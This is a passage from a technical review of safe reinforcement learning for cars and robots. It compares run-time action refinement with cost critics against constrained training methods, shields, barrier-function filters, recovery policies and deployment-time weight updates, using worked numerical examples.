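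The same problem affects methods that only choose among a policy's own actions. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a critic trained on recorded data and used to score actions from a robot policy that has been trained further. Because the improved policy's actions differ from the recorded ones, the report uses in-sample learning to keep the critic's estimates conservative.

One can measure drift by calculating the distance from each visited state to the nearest state in the critics' training data, after scaling each of the state's nine numbers by its usual spread. If this distance is larger with refinement than with the policy alone on the same seeds, refinement is leading the car into less familiar states. *G2MAF* compares the size of each correction with typical distances between recorded actions, which helps check individual actions but does not detect drift in states.

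### Stuck corrections and missed deadlines

Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle and can steer left or right, with a predicted cost of 10 - 8a² for steering action a. To meet a cost limit of 6, the car must steer by at least 0.71 in either direction. At a = 0 the slope is zero, so gradient descent on the cost leaves the action unchanged. If it starts from a = 0.01 with a step size of 0.03, each step multiplies a by 1.48, and it takes 11 steps to reach an acceptable action. A loop limited to five steps would fail, even though there are acceptable actions in both directions.

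Flat regions can occur where the danger is greatest. If a critic predicts the probability of a collision through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the slope is about 25 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. Normalising the gradient restores the step length, and differentiating the value before the sigmoid avoids the flattening. Chen and Nan normalise the gradient, and their module's initial sampling does not depend on the slope.

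Projection can create a flat region as well. In a training experiment with a single fixed state, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) updated an action 50 times by differentiating through a projection onto the safe set. The action did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, because moving it that way does not change the projected point. Han and Feng's loop avoids this particular problem by calculating the gradient at the action itself and clipping afterwards.

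The slowest decisions matter more than the average for meeting deadlines. At twenty decisions a second, a car makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so if 0.01% of them are late, it misses about seven deadlines an hour. Han and Feng's published averages leave plenty of time, but they give little information about such rare delays. Engineers should measure the slowest decisions on the car's own computer while its other software is running. If any code compiles on first use, they should also give it a trial run before the car moves off.

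### What to log and when to use the fallback

The following triggers are reasoned starting points for the car, not values from an experiment:

| Log at every control step | When to use the fallback |
|---|---|
| Whether refinement acted | Its share of steps over a minute is more than twice the highest seen in testing |
| Distance between the nominal and executed actions | The distance exceeds the largest correction tested |
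| Disagreement among cost critics | No action passes according to the most pessimistic critic |
| Remaining violation (predicted cost minus the limit) | It is above zero for every action the loop tried |
| Time used | No acceptable action is ready after 40 of the 50 milliseconds |
| Distance from the training states | It exceeds the 99.9th percentile from normal test drives for several steps in a row |

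The last trigger requires several steps in a row above the 99.9th percentile because even normal driving exceeds it about 72 times an hour. A fallback that starts too easily can make the system useless, as Recovery RL's zero success rate shows. The triggers therefore need testing on complete drives, with separate seeds for tuning and for the final test.

Published thresholds do not transfer easily between tasks. Chen and Nan's recovery network takes over at a predicted collision risk of 0.50 in the mazes, 0.80 in the reaching task and 0.97 in the wall task, if the robot is also close to an obstacle and moving towards it. When two critics' risk estimates differ by 0.30, their method attempts a correction instead of starting recovery.

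The intervention rate also shows how much the system depends on refinement. In the wall task, Chen and Nan's module averaged 15.8 corrections and 10.8 recovery actions per run of about 66 steps, so it intervened in roughly 40% of steps. At that rate, the module is a regular part of the controller and needs to be tested as one.

The log should also include the state, the nominal action, the executed action and the software version, so engineers can rerun any decision. Thirty numbers per decision, at four bytes each, take up less than 9 megabytes an hour.

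## Compared with building the constraint into training

If a controller needs correcting in 40% of its steps, as in Chen and Nan's wall task, constrained training may be the better option. Constrained policy optimisation solves a small constrained problem at each update, while Lagrangian training penalises cost with an adjustable weight.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Each round of Achiam and colleagues' algorithm begins by running the current policy and recording its drives. These give estimates of the expected cost J_c and of two gradients with respect to the weights, g for reward and b for cost. The algorithm then looks for the change in weights, Δ, that solves

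maximise g · Δ  subject to  J_c + b · Δ ≤ d  and  ½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ δ

The objective and the cost constraint are linear approximations, so they are accurate only for small changes to the policy. The last condition keeps the change small. Its left side approximates the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action distributions differ. The policies within a divergence of δ from the old one form the trust region.

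The performance difference lemma uses the states that the new policy will visit, but the available states come from the old policy's drives. The trust region also limits the error from this mismatch.

Suppose a policy has two weights, and H is the identity matrix, so that δ = 0.02 allows changes of length up to 0.2. The current cost is 18, the limit is 20, g = (3, 4) and b = (0, 25). Without the cost constraint, the best change is (0.12, 0.16), which raises the reward by 1.0 and the cost to 22. With the constraint, the second weight can rise by only 0.08, so the best change is (0.183, 0.08), which raises the reward by 0.87 and the cost to 20.

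If the current cost is 26, no change within the trust region meets the limit, because the second weight would have to fall by 0.24. The algorithm then takes a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

Δ = -√( 2δ / (bᵀ H⁻¹ b) ) H⁻¹ b

In the example this is (0, -0.2), which lowers the cost to 21, and the next update can make the remaining reduction. After either kind of step, a line search shortens the change if more accurate estimates from the same drives show that the change breaks a constraint.

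Even without the straight-line approximations, an update can exceed the limit, because the new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 - γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess could be as high as 140, on a limit of 20. Reducing it to 1 at the same ε would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. (In practice ε also shrinks when the policies are closer together, so the requirement is less extreme.) *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which derives a similar bound, notes that neither bound includes errors in estimating costs and advantages from recorded drives.

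The algorithm does much better in experiments than the bound suggests. In Achiam and colleagues' two simplest tasks, the cost stayed almost exactly at the limit. They also added a learned model's estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. This safety margin nearly cancelled the remaining approximation errors. A fixed penalty was much harder to set. For a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

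### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training uses an adaptive multiplier λ, like the one suggested earlier for the refinement loop, but changes it between policy updates. The policy learns to maximise J_r - λ (J_c - d), while λ follows the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c - d))

Here α is a small learning rate. This is easier to implement than constrained policy optimisation, but λ adjusts late. Suppose α = 0.1 and each policy update changes the cost by 5 - λ, so the cost is steady only at λ = 5. If the cost starts at its limit of 20 and λ starts at 0, the cost climbs to 36 after five updates. By the tenth update it is back near 20, but λ has reached 10, twice the value that holds the cost steady. The cost therefore keeps falling, to 4 at the fifteenth update, before it rises and the cycle repeats.

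Achiam and colleagues saw a similar delay with their four-legged robot. Lagrangian training roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, around update 350, and then the cost spiked before λ had risen enough to control it. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the ordinary update is integral control, because λ adds up past violations. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. In the example, adding half the current excess to the penalty weight limits the peak to about 27 and removes nearly all the undershoot.

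Han and Feng train their driving policy with a controller of this kind, but their printed formula adds all three terms to the previous multiplier λ. The proportional term then acts as the ordinary integral update, the derivative term acts as a proportional one, and the integral term accumulates twice, which encourages oscillation. Calculating λ directly from the three terms avoids this problem.

*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a flow policy with an augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty grows with the square of the excess cost. The penalty starts at a predicted cost of h - λ/ρ, where h is the limit, λ is the Lagrange multiplier and ρ sets the penalty's strength. With h = 6, λ = 2 and ρ = 1, it starts at 4, so training discourages costly actions before the predicted cost reaches the limit. On all seven simulated safety tasks tested, the policy's average final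 cost was within the limit, with competitive rewards.

A budget on total cost does not suit every constraint. In walking, for example, a gentle step does not make up for an earlier one that overloaded a joint. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shrink both the current reward and the weight of all future rewards whenever a violation occurs. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, their method matched the most natural gait of an established specialist method. It reached its best gait after 21 million training steps, while the specialist method took 90 million. The method does not cap total cost in general, and it gives no guarantee for individual actions.

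### Pessimism about the simulator

These methods enforce the limit only in the training simulator, so the real car can still exceed it. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, raise the training cost wherever the simulated cars disagree about what an action will do:

c(s, a) + κ v(s, a)

To calculate v, the method applies the same action in the same state to several simulated cars, then adds up the variances of the numbers that describe the next state. For example, if four cars brake equally hard from 20 metres per second and reach 19.3, 19.4, 19.6 and 19.7, the speeds have a variance of 0.025. With κ = 10, this adds 0.25 to the cost. Any constrained training method can then use the higher cost.

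The penalty is justified by a proof that the real car's expected cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term proportional to the distance between the simulated and real next states. If the penalty covers that term, a policy that meets the limit in training also meets it on the road. However, v measures disagreement between simulators, so it does not detect errors they share. If every simulated tyre grips too well in the same way, v stays small and the penalty does not account for the error. The proof rules this out by assuming that the real physics is close to the simulated range and that the simulated outcomes always have some minimum spread.

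SPiDR was tested on real machines, whereas Han and Feng tested only in simulation. Its policies kept a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot within their cost limits without any real-world training. Policies trained on varied physics alone met the limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines. The real-world tests were small, with five trials for each car policy and ten for each robot policy. In simulation, SPiDR needed only about eight simulated copies per step to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training.

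The main drawback is that the policy avoids anything uncertain, including actions that would be safe in reality. To reduce this caution, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large κ and lowering it in real trials until the measured cost approaches the limit. The policy has to be retrained for each value of κ.

This also affects how to read Han and Feng's comparison, in which SPiDR sometimes stopped the agent completely. They varied the physics over much wider ranges than As and colleagues did, and they note that SPiDR's penalty can become too cautious when the ranges are wide. If they trained SPiDR on those same ranges, the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

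### One output for two states

Suppose a policy has no input that distinguishes a wet road from a dry one. The largest safe throttle is 0.4 on the wet road and 0.8 on the dry one, but the policy must output the same value for both. If the safety constraint must hold in each state, constrained training limits the throttle to 0.4 on both roads, which is needlessly slow on the dry one.

Refinement can do better if its cost critic receives a measurement of the road's grip. If the fixed policy always proposes a throttle of 0.8, the loop leaves that unchanged on the dry road and lowers it to 0.4 on the wet one. If the two roads are equally common, the average throttle is 0.6 instead of 0.4.

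This advantage depends on the fixed policy proposing 0.8. If it proposes 0.4, the action passes on both roads, and Han and Feng's loop never raises it to 0.8. The car must also apply the full correction, because averaging 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.6, which is unsafe on the wet road. Finally, the critic must be accurate. If it places the wet-road boundary at 0.7, the refined car uses 0.7, while the trained policy stays at 0.4, which is safe.

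A limit on average cost would let the trained policy use the same throttle on both roads, even if that throttle is too high for the wet road and too low for the dry one. For example, if the cost is the amount by which the throttle exceeds the safe value, an average limit of 0.1 permits a throttle of 0.6 on both roads.

Han and Feng prove a general version of this problem for rewards. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and the wrong choice loses at least m, then any policy that cannot distinguish them loses an average of at least m/2 in one of them, and more data does not lower this bound. They solve this with the encoder, and a policy trained with the grip measurement as an input could likewise learn 0.4 and 0.8 without refinement. The advantage of refinement in this example is that it can add new information when retraining the policy is not allowed.

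### The main differences

| | Constrained training | Action refinement |
|---|---|---|
| When violations occur | During training, and in deployment if conditions differ | In deployment, and while collecting dangerous data for the critics |
| Who bears the computing cost | The developer, during training | Every machine, at every decision |
| Changing the limit | A new training run, unless the limit is an input | A new number in the code |
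| Hazards far ahead | The policy can change its whole approach | The loop adjusts one action at a time |
| Critic errors at run time | No direct effect, because the critics no longer run | A direct effect on the action |
| Guarantees | Bounds on average cost, often very loose | Bounds that need very accurate critics |
| Revalidation | All test drives | Test drives in which the loop would act, plus the run-time system |

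Constraint violations during training do no harm in a simulator but can destroy a real robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods can violate the limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need safeguards during both training and deployment.

Newer methods offer some protection during training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the initial policy is safe, violations have a high probability of staying within a calculable margin throughout training. But the number of drives needed for each update grows with the number of weights. The formula requires about 520 million drives per update for a policy with 130,000 weights, if gradient estimates are at most 1 per weight, the error tolerance is 0.1 and the chance of failure per update is 0.1%.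 Policies trained with a practical version worked on a real humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

### Avoiding states with no safe action

The best argument for constrained training is that a policy can learn to avoid states from which no action is safe. Suppose a car approaches a blind bend at 25 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared. It needs 62.5 metres to stop, but only 50 metres of road are visible. If a lorry has stopped around the bend, it will come into view too late for the car to avoid it by braking.

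To be safe, the car must slow to 22.4 metres per second before the bend, which takes eleven control steps of full braking. One step of full braking shortens the stopping distance by only 1.2 metres. If the cost critic's predictions are for one action followed by a return to the fixed policy, it predicts nearly the same risk of collision for full braking as for full throttle. Its slope therefore does little to move the loop's action toward braking, even if its predictions are accurate.

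In constrained training, the car hits the lorry in some simulated drives. These collisions raise the estimated cost of all the states leading up to the bend. The policy can change its actions in every one of those states, so it can learn to approach the bend at 22 metres per second. This may help explain why constrained training led to far fewer unsafe steps than correction alone in Zhang and colleagues' speed-limit task.

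Training can teach this only if the simulator includes stopped lorries and weak brakes. Retraining the critic on refined drives would also help the loop, but if the critic has to learn a new way of approaching every bend, retraining it involves much of the same work as training a new policy.

### What refinement saves

The best argument for refinement is that it leaves most of an approved system's behaviour unchanged. Suppose the original validation recorded 10,000 drives, and in 9,300 of them the nominal action passes the cost test at every step. As long as the calculation causes no delays, the refined car would have taken the same actions in those drives, so their results still hold. Engineers can identify these drives by running the cost critic on the old recordings. They then need to repeat only the other 700 and test the run-time code separately. A retrained policy may act differently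 in any drive, so they would need to repeat all 10,000.

Saving computing time is a weaker argument for adjusting actions at deployment. As and colleagues trained some of their policies in under an hour on one graphics card. Han and Feng's method takes 9.2 milliseconds to refine each decision, so an hour of computing covers about 390,000 decisions, or roughly five and a half hours of driving if the method runs at every step. For a large fleet, retraining once takes far less computing time, and the cars don't need powerful graphics cards.

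With fast training, a developer could also train separate policies for limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 in an afternoon and let the operator choose among them. Each policy would need its own validation, but so would a refined system at each limit. Refinement is more convenient when the limit can take many values or when the training simulator is no longer available.

### Updating the weights during deployment

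A policy can also keep training after deployment, with limits on how far its weights can move. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates a range for each weight within which the policy provably keeps choosing safe actions on its original task, and clips each weight to its range after every update, just as the refinement loop clips a throttle.

These ranges come from a method that bounds the outputs a network can produce when its weights vary within given intervals. The policy is safe in a state if its most probable action is safe. With n safe actions, this holds whenever their combined probability exceeds n/(n + 1), because at least one of them then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%.

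They tested the method on a small grid in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes. After training on one layout, the agent adapted to another. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

| Method | Safe runs on the old layout | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 0% |
| Unrestricted update | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 100% |
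| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

In a second task, avoiding poisoned apples, every method produced only safe runs on the old layout. The methods other than SafeAdapt had become unsafe only in some states that their runs did not reach. SafeAdapt's reward on the old layout also fell, from 1.96 to 0.91.

The proof requires a finite list of states and actions, with a label for every unsafe combination, so it does not apply directly to a car with a continuous throttle. It also holds only for the original task, so it does not cover actions that become unsafe if the brakes weaken.

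Alfarra and colleagues tested deployment-time updates on a real four-legged robot with weights attached to two legs. The robot adapted for four minutes using its own computer. Every 128 control steps, it made one small update to raise the value that a frozen critic predicted for recently observed states. The method prioritizes states with low predicted values and adds a bonus for uncertain predictions, to avoid overconfident updates.

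The robot's average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, and it improved on all five commands tested. In simulation, the adapted policies performed as well as the original on flat ground. Unlike action refinement, this method needs no gradient calculation in most control steps.

The experiments included no cost critic or cost limit, so they do not show that such updates make a robot safer. One could subtract a multiple of the predicted cost from the objective, but an error in the cost critic could then change the policy's behaviour in many states. Removing the action-refinement loop restores the original policy immediately, whereas undoing weight updates requires a saved copy of the original. A robot that updates its weights also keeps changing its behaviour after validation.

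### Training a policy to work with refinement

A developer who can retrain the policy can also combine the two approaches by running the refinement loop during training, as Zhang and colleagues did with their correction. The policy can then learn which proposals lead to good results after correction.

The policy can come to depend on the loop. In the two-road example, suppose the loop reduces every proposal above 0.4 to exactly 0.4 on the wet road. Lowering the proposal from 0.8 to 0.7 then makes no difference there, so training on wet drives does not push the policy towards lower proposals. Dry drives favour 0.8, so the policy learns to propose 0.8 on both roads. This works well unless the loop misses a deadline on a wet road and does not reduce the proposal in time.

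Anisimov and colleagues make the related criticism that run-time safety systems can hide that an updated policy has lost safe behaviour it had learned. Keeping the loop and also penalising the predicted cost of the nominal action reduces the policy's dependence on the loop. In the example, however, a strong penalty pushes the nominal action back towards 0.4 and gives up the extra speed on the dry road. Switching the loop off in a random share of training drives would also expose the policy to its own mistakes. In either case, the developer should also test the policy with the loop off to find out how dangerous a loop failure would be.

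## Compared with shields and safety filters

If the refinement loop misses its deadline, a shield placed just before the motors can still block an unsafe action from the policy. The shield needs a description of what is safe, which can be a set of rules with a simplified model, equations of motion, a one-step prediction learned from data, or a learned estimate of risk.

### Rules and a simplified model

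*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for computing a shield before the system runs. The method requires a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the tank never overflows". It also requires an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real environment can do.

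One example is a valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

The algorithm treats this as a game with 602 states, in which the environment may choose any flow that the abstraction permits. It finds all the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of them. For example, the shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank to its limit.

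If the system starts in one of these states and the environment stays within the abstraction, no violation can occur, however bad the policy is. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. But an inflow of 3 litres per second, which the abstraction rules out, could raise the level from 93 to 102 litres and make the tank overflow.

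Because such a shield plans ahead, it could slow the car in time for the blind bend from the previous section, provided its abstraction includes stopped lorries. But an engineer has to anticipate the stopped lorry and divide speed and distance into a manageable number of states.

The shield can check the actions of a policy that no longer learns. When it blocks an action, it substitutes the first safe action on the policy's ranked list of alternatives, or an arbitrary safe action if the policy does not supply a list. For a car choosing between lanes, a reward critic could rank the alternatives.

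### Equations of motion

A control barrier function h(x) measures how far a state x is from danger. It is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u under action u, the filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ -α h(x)

The left side is the rate of change of h. The margin may shrink, but α limits how fast, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that a system starting in the safe region never leaves it.

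Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance D with speed v, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/10, so h = D - v²/10 is the distance that an emergency stop would leave. For an acceleration u, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5 (αh / v - 1)

With v = 20 and α = 1, the limit on u at 100 metres from the obstacle is 10, which is more than the car can achieve, so the filter does nothing. At 50 metres, the filter requires braking at 2.5, and at 40 metres it requires full braking at 5. With α = 2, the car may still coast at 50 metres.

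The guarantee holds only if the equations are right. If the brakes have half their assumed force, the car needs 80 metres to stop, so from 50 metres away it hits the obstacle at 12 metres per second even under full braking. The guarantee also assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a car at this speed travels a metre between decisions, so h needs a margin.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the action must also affect the rate of change of h directly. The simpler choice h = D - 10 does not meet this condition, because it shrinks at the rate v whatever throttle the filter chooses. Extended versions of the method handle such cases.

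Finally, every safe state must have an allowed action that satisfies the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that safety and actuator limits can conflict and leave the filter without a solution. This could happen to a car with short gaps in front and behind. For systems with linear dynamics, their tests can rule this out in advance for a whole region of states.

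A valid filter does not ensure that the system completes its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can create unwanted resting points and endless cycles, even if the original controller always reaches its goal. Shields, like refinement, can therefore cause standstills.

The predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a backup plan at every step and does not need a function h. The plan's first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, all its predicted states stay within the limits, and it ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car's plan could end with it standing still on the hard shoulder. Stopping from 25 metres per second takes five seconds, so the plan needs 100 steps.

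The filter executes the first action of its plan, then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it continues the last one that worked. The system stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires a model with a reliable estimate of its own errors, a valid final set and a workable plan at the start. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and guides the system back to where the original filter works.

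Speeding up a filter can also remove its guarantee. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) offer a learned approximation of their industrial filter for systems with little computing time, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

### A linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the necessary model from data. For a measured quantity m that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature, a small network predicts how strongly each control affects its next value:

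next m ≈ m(s) + g(s) · a

The closest action that keeps this prediction within the limit is

a = a0 - λ g  with  λ = max(0, [ m(s) + g · a0 - C ] / ‖g‖²)

With several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the closest allowed action if at most one limit binds at a time and the limits do not conflict. The learned model is not guaranteed to be accurate.

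In four simulated tasks of steering a ball or a spaceship inside walls, the layer prevented every violation in all ten training runs per task. The policies started out random, so the layer did not depend on their having already learned to avoid violations. This makes the result more relevant to a frozen policy than results from experiments in which the policy had time to adapt.

Dalal and colleagues first tried something close to cost-only refinement. They trained a network on states and actions together, then used gradient descent at every decision to reduce violations while staying close to a0. This corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow, could stop at a local optimum, and needed carefully chosen step sizes and a penalty weight for each constraint. Han and Feng's run times suggest that speed is now less of a problem, but the other difficulties remain.

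They also found that a more accurate model can make a worse safety layer. The network predicted better when its training data came from holding one random action for a whole episode, but the layer worked better when the data came from taking a new random action at every step, because varied actions reveal more about the slopes.

A one-step prediction avoids the errors that build up in a critic's training targets, but it covers only one step. In Han and Feng's car, full braking for a twentieth of a second changes the next position by about 6 millimetres. A layer that limits only the distance to an obstacle would react about a metre before the limit, even though the car needs 40 metres to stop. So the measured quantity has to include speed, as the stopping-distance margin h does.

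### Recovery policies

Switching to a recovery policy keeps the system safe if the risk critic triggers the switch early enough and the recovery policy can return the system to safety from every state in which it takes over. When both are learned, there is usually no proof that either condition holds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines recovery with a learned dynamics model that estimates its own uncertainty.

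Predicting failures further ahead does not always improve safety. Ju and colleagues use their critic to correct actions instead of switching policies, but they also have to choose how far ahead it predicts. For their four-legged robot, predicting falls over the next 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too conservative under unfamiliar disturbances. The filter then intervened more often, which lowered the reward and sometimes also the success rate.

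Allowing extra slack when the critics disagree is sensible if the critics' slope is untrustworthy, but it weakens the filter in unfamiliar states. Switching to a recovery policy depends only on the critic's predicted risk, not on its slope.

### The nearest action and the best one

Barrier filters, predictive filters and the linear safety layer all choose an action close to the proposed one. Suppose a machine has two controls, the policy proposes a0 = (0.8, 0), and the allowed actions satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 0.4. The reward is

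-(a1 - 1)² - 9 a2²

The nearest allowed action is (0.6, -0.2), which lowers both controls by 0.2 and has a reward of -0.52. The best allowed action is (0.46, -0.06), with a reward of -0.324. The nearest action has a lower reward because it changes both controls equally, although the reward is far more sensitive to the second.

The solution to Han and Feng's optimisation problem lies between these two choices. Its reward is -0.329 with a distance weight of β = 1 and -0.411 with β = 10. As β grows further, the solution approaches the nearest action.

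This advantage depends on the reward critic's accuracy. If the critic swapped the weights on the two controls and learned -9(a1 - 1)² - a2², the allowed action with the highest predicted reward at β = 0 would be (0.94, -0.54). Its true reward is -2.63, five times as bad as that of the nearest action. Choosing the nearest action uses no reward information, so errors in the reward critic cannot affect that choice.

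Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projecting an optimal unconstrained policy onto the safe set does not usually give the optimal safe policy. They prove that choosing the action with the best value inside the safe set does give that policy, if the value function is exact and is computed for optimal, safe actions from then on.

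A critic for a fixed policy does not meet that condition, but a weaker result still holds. Suppose the reward critic is exact for the shielded policy. The shield's own action is in the safe set, so the best action in that set has a reward advantage of at least zero. By the performance difference lemma, choosing the best action at every step cannot lower the total reward.

Projection also creates the flat regions mentioned earlier. The proposals (0.8, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.2) all become (0.6, -0.2) and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. Aliasing does more harm when training differentiates through the projection than when training treats the shield as part of the environment. A penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions helps in both cases.

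Aliasing can still distort what the critics learn, even when the policy is frozen. If the training data pair each outcome with the proposed action, the critic learns a slope of zero along the line through the three proposals. That leaves no gradient to move the action towards the safe set during refinement. The data should therefore record the action the machine executed.

### Shields that rest on learned costs

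Some recent shields use the same kind of cost critic as refinement does. In continuous tasks, the Latent Q-Barrier of Kwon and colleagues samples eight actions from a frozen policy and compares each one's predicted future cost, taken as the highest estimate from four critics, with the remaining budget. An action within the budget has a weight of 1, and an action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget by x has a weight of e^(-x).

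If the budget is 5 and three candidates have predicted costs of 4, 6 and 8, the shield picks them with probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. It therefore picks an action that exceeds the budget about 29% of the time, even though one within the budget is available. The probabilities also depend on the unit of cost. Dividing all the costs and the budget by ten would make the three choices almost equally likely.

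Kwon and colleagues compared the shield with SCARED, the training method behind its frozen policy. In one navigation task, the shield lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the return from 0.62 to 0.90. In a running task, it lowered the cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return also fell, from 253 to 154. When they varied the budget, the shield achieved the highest return in four of five tasks and exceeded the budget mainly when the budget was close to zero.

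Part of the improvement may come from training rather than the run-time filter, because the shield's extra training losses also change the encoder that the policy uses. In two navigation tasks, the shield's cost was initially higher than SCARED's and became lower only in the second or third episode. In 10 to 30% of steps, the highest of the four critics' estimates was below the observed cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

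One version rejects all candidate actions whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, unless every candidate exceeds it. This version performed similarly in most tasks, but in the running task with the lower return, it raised both return and cost. A strict rule is therefore not necessarily safer when it relies on wrong estimates.

The Constraint Projection Safety Shield, by Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also tracks a budget, but tests only the cost of the next step. This cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The limit is

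τ = remaining budget / remaining steps × traffic factor

The traffic factor is at most 1 and falls in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the proposed action's predicted risk exceeds τ, the shield replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, τ starts at 0.1 in light traffic. Halfway through, τ is 0.04 if the car has used 8 of the budget, or 0.2 if it has used none. After an otherwise perfectly safe drive, the last step may use the entire budget, which could permit a near-collision.

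Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within the budget if the step limits add up to no more than the budget. After 100 steps without cost, however, the limits add up to five times the budget. A simpler argument does not need this condition. Each step's cost may be at most the remaining budget, so the total cannot exceed the budget. Both arguments require accurate cost predictions and an acceptable fallback in every state.

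Across four simulated driving tasks, the same learned policy had a collision rate of 8.2% without the shield and 0.7% with it. This comparison isolates the effect of the shield but not that of the budget rule, because it includes no shield with a fixed limit. The detailed results also look unreliable, because most of the standard deviations are identical across collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance, which is implausible for such different quantities.

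SEditor (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) replaces the search for a safe action with a second policy. One network proposes an action to maximise reward, and a second network, the editor, changes it to reduce constraint violations while losing as little predicted reward as possible. The editor corrects the action in one pass, while refinement takes several steps. With a frozen policy, one could train only the editor. But the editor's corrections are stored in its weights, so a new cost limit may require retraining. It also does not check whether its output meets the limit.

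### Guarantees, caution and auditing

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Logical shield | Formal rules, a finite model that covers all real behaviour | No violations |
| Barrier filter | Exact dynamics, a valid function h | The state stays in the safe region |
| Predictive filter | Dynamics with known uncertainty, a safe final set | Safety at all times with a chosen probability |
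| Linear safety layer | Recorded steps with varied actions | The nearest action that meets the predicted limit, if only one limit binds |
| Recovery policy | A risk critic, a policy that can rescue the system | Usually nothing if both are learned |
| Cost-critic shield | Cost predictions, candidate actions | A budget bound that includes the prediction errors |
| Action refinement | Reward and cost critics with accurate slopes | A limit on average cost if the critics are exact and every correction succeeds |

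Stronger guarantees usually require more caution. The tank's shield never lets the valve open above 93 litres, even if the inflow rarely reaches its maximum. A cost critic that predicts averages would sometimes allow this, and would occasionally be wrong. The shield's caution wastes only a little of the tank's capacity, but in dense traffic, a shield that allows for the worst possible behaviour of every other driver might never let the car merge.

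Rules and equations are also easier to audit than learned critics. An engineer can check the 93-litre limit by hand or recompute the stopping distance behind a braking command. The engineer can also reproduce a critic's predicted cost of 6.2 from the logs and compare it with measured costs, but cannot tell from the network's weights why it is 6.2 rather than 5.8. The assumptions behind a verified shield are written down, so it is easier to notice when one no longer holds.

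### A verified shield after refinement

A system can use refinement to find a good action and a verified shield to ensure that it is allowed. The shield must come last, after the refinement loop, the blend with the nominal action and any smoothing, because any change to its output can invalidate its guarantee.

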